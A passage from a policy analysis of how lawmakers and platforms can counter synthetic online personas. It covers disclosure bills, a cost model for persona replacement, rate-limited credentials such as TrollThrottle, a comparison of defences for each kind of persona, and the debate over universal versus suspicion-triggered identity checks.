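US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require chatbots to tell users at regular intervals that they are not human. Like SB 243, it targets companies that offer chatbots to the public. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. AB 410 remains the clearest model for a state that wants to regulate covert accounts, though its platform provisions would be the most exposed to a constitutional challenge.

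The EU is concentrating on the rules it already has. The Commission has invited companies that signed the code to join two task forces on marking and labelling, and it plans to revise its guidelines as authorities gain experience with enforcement. In a revision, it could explain when a company that rents out a model shares responsibility for a bot built on it.

In a copyright consultation that closed in February 2025, the UK government asked whether AI output should carry labels. The closest existing rule for political personas comes from the Elections Act 2022, which requires digital campaign material to show the name and address of whoever is behind it. The rule covers paid advertisements from anyone, but it covers unpaid posts mainly when they come from parties, candidates or registered campaigners. A British Ruth who only posted comments for an operator who had never registered as a campaigner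 would normally fall outside it.

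## Which mix of defences suits which kind of persona?

Disclosure laws can punish operators who have been identified, but platforms have to deal with the rest. A platform can discourage operators who run personas for money by making the average persona cost more to replace than it earns, even if it doesn't catch every one.

### An illustrative cost model

Suppose a persona posts r times a day and each post is worth u dollars to its operator. The platform removes a fraction h of the operator's personas each day, and each replacement costs c. On average, the persona earns r × u a day and costs c × h a day to replace. It stops paying when

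r × u < c × h

Rate limits lower r, verification raises c and detection raises h. The invented figures below start with a persona that posts 50 times a day at one cent a post, costs 30 cents to replace and has a 10% chance of removal each day.

| What the platform does | Earnings per day | Replacement cost per day | Does the persona pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $0.50 | $0.03 | Yes |
| Verification raises c to $3 | $0.50 | $0.30 | Yes |
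| Detection raises h to 0.2 | $0.50 | $0.06 | Yes |
| Both of these | $0.50 | $0.60 | No |
| Rate limit halves r, c rises to $0.90, h rises to 0.3 | $0.25 | $0.27 | No |

Verification alone would have to raise the cost per persona, c, above $5, slightly more than the average price of a phone verification in Japan. Detection alone would have to remove the average persona within about 14 hours, before it earns back its 30-cent cost. Combining several moderate measures can achieve the same result because their effects multiply.

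A platform can also lower u, for example by ignoring likes from suspect accounts or refusing to share advertising revenue with them. Hiding an account's posts without telling the operator has a similar effect, since the operator keeps running an account that nobody sees. *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers own reward processes* (2013) proposed an older version of this idea, in which defenders let attackers take over decoy computers so that the attackers could no longer be sure how many of their machines would work.

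The quantities in the model also affect each other. A persona that posts more gives detectors more evidence. If h rises in proportion to r, a limit that halves a persona's posts also halves its risk of removal, so the persona stays as profitable per post. The spammer would still need twice as many personas to publish the same amount. An operator will probably also run a $3 account more carefully than a 30-cent one, so stronger verification may make detection harder.

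### The price of a crowd

Replacement costs also affect how many personas an operator runs. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) considers a reward R that participants share according to how many identities each has. Somebody with x identities, facing y identities that belong to others, gains

R × x / (x + y) − c × x

If a $10 reward is split equally among identities, with three others already sharing it and a cost of 10 cents each, one identity earns a net $2.40 and two earn $3.80. Extending the example, profit is highest with 14 identities. At $1 each, the best number falls to two or three, and above $1.50 it is one. Each extra identity adds less than the one before, so a platform can shrink a fake crowd by imposing a cost per identity far below the total reward. Votes and trending lists work in a similar way, although the value of the prize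 is often harder to estimate.

*TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) limits comments per person instead of accounts per person. Independent verifiers confirm that somebody is real and has not enrolled before, and an issuer then gives them an anonymous credential. Under a limit of 20 comments a day, the holder signs each comment with the date and a number from 1 to 20. If they reuse a number that day, the two signatures carry the same code and the site discards the second comment. Otherwise nobody can link the comments to each other. Participating sites share a public ledger, so the limit applies across all of them.

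If each person can post at most τ comments a day, an operator who wants n comments in a day needs the identities of n/τ people, rounded up. Esiyok and colleagues applied this to an estimate of 3.4 million election-related tweets from highly active bots, which they treated as one week's output before the 2016 US election. Under a limit of 20 a day, an operator would need 24,178 identities to match that output. At about $26 each, the average price at which people in a laboratory study would sell their Facebook accounts, they would cost $634,501. Phone codes for the same number of X accounts would cost about $2,400 at the Cambridge prices.

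The $634,501 is a rough estimate. Buying 24,000 accounts at once would probably raise the price, but people might accept less to lend a credential than to sell an account with their photos in it. The estimate is only about half the $1.25 million budget that the paper gives for Russia's Internet Research Agency before the election.

The system would add little to a site's computing costs, about $3.60 for the 4.9 million comments that Reddit received on a busy day in 2019. The burden falls on people who comment a lot, because they hit the same limit as the bots. Sites also lose the ability to enforce persistent bans, because they can't link an abusive commenter's old comments to new ones made under another nickname.

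### Where the model fails

State-funded operators don't need their personas to earn money. Suppose a government runs 1,000 personas, loses a fifth every day and pays $25 for each replacement, the median fee for jobs such as credential fraud on the marketplace described earlier. It would spend about $1.8 million a year, which many governments could afford. If each replacement required a different real person, it would have to recruit 73,000 people a year in secret, unless it issued the credentials itself.

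Market prices are also a poor guide to what states pay. Anton Dek told the University of Cambridge that state actors are hard to see in the market for phone verifications because they often rely on their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work. Removal may not even be a loss for state actors. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake network can spread as much confusion as the network itself.

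The model also fails for a single persuasive persona. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview posted about one comment every three days and lasted an average of 125 days, by the rough estimate given earlier. Even if each replacement account cost $25, such a persona would be profitable whenever a comment was worth more than 60 cents to its operator. Neither rate limits nor a limit of one account per person would stop it.

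In the model, a persona earns the same every day, but real accounts often become more valuable as they age and gain followers, and sellers price them accordingly. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that lists fresh TikTok accounts separately from accounts with 1,000 followers. It also sells accounts that have already passed China's real-name check, so a buyer can skip both the waiting and the verification.

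Early detection matters much more for such accounts. Suppose an account is useless until it is 30 days old. If the platform removes 10% of new accounts each day, only about 4% survive the month, and at 30 cents per registration an operator pays about $7 for each survivor. If the platform removes 20% a day, only one in 800 survives, and each survivor costs about $240. With removal still at 10%, a tenfold increase in the registration cost would raise the cost per survivor only to about $70. But an account that does little produces almost no evidence for detection, and if the platform removes just 1% a day, a survivor costs 41 cents.

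Finally, c is the cost of replacing a persona, which may be much lower than the cost of creating the first one. An operator might spend $3 finding somebody willing to pass a selfie check. If that person can verify another account two minutes after a ban, at the 20 cents of labour estimated earlier, the daily replacement cost in the example above would fall from 60 cents to 4 cents and the persona would be profitable again. Verification therefore does little to raise c unless a ban also stops the same person from verifying new accounts.

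The model omits the effects on honest users too. A platform that catches more personas by lowering its detector's threshold also flags more real people, and a check that costs an operator $3 makes real newcomers spend time or give up privacy.

### Five kinds of persona

Nobody has tested all these defences against each other, so the table contains judgements based on the costs and the evidence for each one.

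| Persona | Most useful defences | Defences that help little | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Rate limits, small sign-up costs, filters for repeated text and links | Identity documents, which cost users more privacy than the problem justifies | Low: new members can post less at first, and filters catch some harmless posts |
| Paid astroturfing | Coordination detection, one account per person where votes count, fines for the client | Reviewing posts one at a time | Moderate: real campaigners who act together may look suspicious |
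| State influence operations | Investigating shared devices and connections, tip-offs between companies, rechecks when an account changes name or country | Fees, phone codes and rate limits | Moderate to high: the platform monitors everybody's behaviour, and country labels can expose exiles |
| Romance scams | Matching a selfie to the profile photos, bans that persist, quick action on victims' reports | Rate limits, AI-text detection | High on sites that check every member's face, low if they check only suspects |
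| Impersonation of a named person | A fast complaints process, matching names and photos, badges based on a real identity check | One account per person, rate limits | Low for most: the person copied has to prove who they are, and parody accounts and namesakes risk removal |

Bulk spam fits the cost model best. Each account earns very little, so a small increase in cost can wipe out the profit, and a platform can usually act without identifying anyone. Content filters are also more useful against spam than against other kinds of persona because a spammer has to repeat a link or a product name.

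Against paid astroturfing, a platform should concentrate on protecting features that count people, for example by counting only verified members' votes. Readers could still misjudge how many people agreed with the views in a comment thread, so the platform would also have to look for coordinated accounts.

Investigators are a better defence against state operations than raising the price of fake accounts, since technical traces and links between accounts exposed the networks that Meta caught. Content policing is a useful supplement when a campaign spreads a forged document or a false claim about voting. The platform still needs to let genuine activists show that they are independent before it removes a suspicious cluster of accounts.

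A romance scam can earn so much that higher account costs barely matter. If a persona takes $5,000 from one victim every hundred days, it earns $50 a day, and at a 10% daily removal rate a replacement would have to cost more than $500 to make the scam unprofitable. A dating site can instead make the deception harder by requiring a selfie that matches the profile photos. A hired worker could still pass with their own photos, but victims and police would then have a picture of a real person. The site would have to check again when the photos changed, and the scammer would try to move the victim to another app before the site noticed.

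A single complaint can be enough against an impersonator, but the burden falls on the victim, who may have to send a company their passport because a stranger stole their photos. A private person may also not know the impostor exists, so the platform can't rely only on complaints.

### Simulations that compare defences

No published experiment appears to test identity checks directly against content policing on synthetic personas. The nearest comparison concerns hate speech. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) built a simulated audience of language-model agents with different profiles and examined three interventions:

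- holding a post back for a set time before it can spread,
- removing the accounts that engaged most with toxic posts, before the post spreads,
- adding a warning label.

Delays resemble a rate limit, removing amplifiers is an account-level control, and labelling is a form of content policing. None of the three was always best. Delays had to be impractically long to work. Removing amplifiers was unreliable where few accounts were connected to each other. Labels could backfire by making unlabelled posts seem more credible. Cutting off a spreading post early disproportionately harmed some benign conversations.

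The result supports combining defences, but the simulation did not test verification because every simulated account was what it appeared to be. The simulation's accuracy also depended heavily on its agents' profiles. Giving every agent the same generic profile worsened the match with real cascades more than removing any single attribute, such as community identity. A simulated test of persona defences could be inaccurate for the same reason if the townspeople arguing with its fake residents were implausibly alike.

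*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) cites an audit of major platforms which found that even moderate delays in taking posts down drastically reduced the benefit of moderation. This is another weakness in the cost model, which counts removals per day but not how soon they happen. A platform that removes a persona 20 hours after a successful post raises h, but the operator may already have reached most of the audience. The paper also cites a simulation in which small obstacles to sharing curbed misinformation. Such obstacles don't require the platform to decide who is human.

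### Checking everyone or only suspects

Governments that want identity checks have tended to propose them for everyone. Turkey's justice minister, Akin Gurlek, announced in April 2026 that users would have to verify their identity to access social media, with the system due within three months. Buyuk (2026), in *Turkey to Require Social Media Users to Verify Their Identities*, reports that Gurlek claimed there was an agreement with major platforms but didn't name them. In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology drafted a rule for all social media users that was still in consultation in February. Biometric Update reports that the department wanted to reduce scams and cybercrime.

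The Philippine draft would base verification on locally registered SIM numbers (Nacional, 2026). This phone check, backed by an official register, could raise the price of numbers, as photo-ID rules for SIM cards apparently have in Japan and Australia, but SIM farms already sell such numbers. The stated aim was that every account "accessible in the Philippines" should belong to a verifiable person or organisation, according to Watchmen Daily Journal's *Social media registration to burden ordinary users, curtail speech* (2026). Read literally, this would cover almost every public account in the world.

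Reddit and X chose to check only accounts that look automated. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 100 out of 10,000 accounts are personas, and that the detector flags 95 of them and 198 of the 9,900 real people. Suppose also that 60% of personas and 3% of real people fail the check.

| Who faces the check | Real people asked | Personas stopped | Real people locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 60 | 297 |
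| Suspects, if the detector flags 95% of personas | 198 | 57 | 6 |
| Suspects, if it flags only 20% of personas | 198 | 12 | 6 |

With a good detector, checking everyone's identity would stop three more personas but lock out 291 more real people, which is a very poor trade-off. With a detector that misses most careful personas, checking everyone would stop 48 more and wrongly exclude about six real people for each one stopped. Universal checks are therefore easiest to justify when detection works badly, as it probably does against slow, well-written personas.

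Identity checks triggered by suspicion also repeat the detector's biases. A user whom software flags for stilted English may also have documents or a face that the verification system handles poorly. People running fake accounts also learn from each request. If ten of their accounts are asked for a selfie after posting through the night and ten quieter ones aren't, they know what to change.

A platform can enforce one account per person if it verifies every user's identity and compares users with each other. Checking only suspected accounts isn't enough, because accounts that never come under suspicion are never compared.

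A compromise between the two is to check people's identity when they ask for a power that personas abuse. Facebook has already asked political advertisers for proof of identity, and Hutchinson notes that X uses an outside verification company, Au10tix, to control access to some features. A platform could apply the same rule to anyone who wants to earn advertising revenue, message many strangers or have their votes count. The rule would spare people who only read and comment, but it would miss personas that only comment.

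### Who favours which approach

Adler and colleagues favour personhood credentials partly because they see faults in the alternatives. They sort existing defences into five groups: behavioural filters such as CAPTCHAs, economic barriers, AI-content detection, checks of faces and documents, and identifiers such as phone numbers. They argue that these often fail against capable AI, exclude people or invade privacy. They also fear that, without such credentials, institutions overwhelmed by AI-run accounts would fall back on systems that link people's legal identities to records of everything they do online.

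Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls proof of personhood "constitutional infrastructure", because it will help determine who can speak, trade and delegate authority online. That is as much an argument for public control over the technology's design as for adopting it.

Schroeder and colleagues start with behaviour instead, so platforms don't have to judge opinions. But they also call stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation. The two sides mostly disagree about which defence should come first.

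They disagree more sharply over how much behaviour reveals. Esiyok and colleagues chose prevention because a politically committed person who posts all day looks much like a paid propagandist, and because operators can adapt to any detector they can study. This is a strong objection to judging accounts one at a time from their public posts, but it is weaker when a platform can see that 40 accounts share a device, which a passionate individual would have no reason to arrange.

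Civil-liberties groups object most to universal checks. Watchmen Daily Journal reports that the Foundation for Media Alternatives in the Philippines shares the government's concern about cybercrime and disinformation but thinks the draft would shift the burden "to ordinary users". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed California's A.B. 1709, a bill to ban under-16s from social media, because it would make every adult user verify their identity. EFF also welcomed a French council's objection that making adults prove their age intrudes on private life.

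EFF points out that even with zero-knowledge proofs, a site can still ask for more than it needs, repeat the request or collect the user's internet address. Somebody who now shows a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several sites every day. People whose documents expire or no longer match their details would suffer most. In *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, EFF also says that such systems can be gamed and create a single point of failure for access to the internet.

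The Age Verification Providers Association, whose industry sells these checks, replies that the fault lies in poor implementation, not in the technology. It supports audits against international standards and "double-blind" checks, in which the provider doesn't know which site the user is visiting and the site doesn't learn who the user is. Even if an audit shows that a system works as promised, a legislature can still require the check on more and more sites, which is a large part of what worries EFF. The same dispute would arise over a personhood credential if it became compulsory.

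Platforms have commercial reasons to prefer light checks. Strict checks drive real users away, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which revenue depends, while users often can't tell that they are talking to bots and so don't leave. A platform would have a reason to intervene if the fakes became bad enough to drive people away, but Schroeder and colleagues expect it to aim for a tolerable number of fakes rather than zero.

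X is an example of these conflicting incentives. Before he bought the company, Elon Musk promised to defeat the spam bots "or die trying". Hutchinson cites reports that the problem has since worsened and suggests that X's own launch of Grok bot accounts may have contributed. These reports don't prove that X tolerates fake accounts for profit, and X lost accounts when it removed chatbots.

Schroeder and colleagues want outside audits and financial penalties because they don't trust the market to correct these incentives. But they warn that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish platforms selectively, or write rules that only today's centralised platforms can follow. The politicians who would write those rules sometimes benefit from manipulation themselves.
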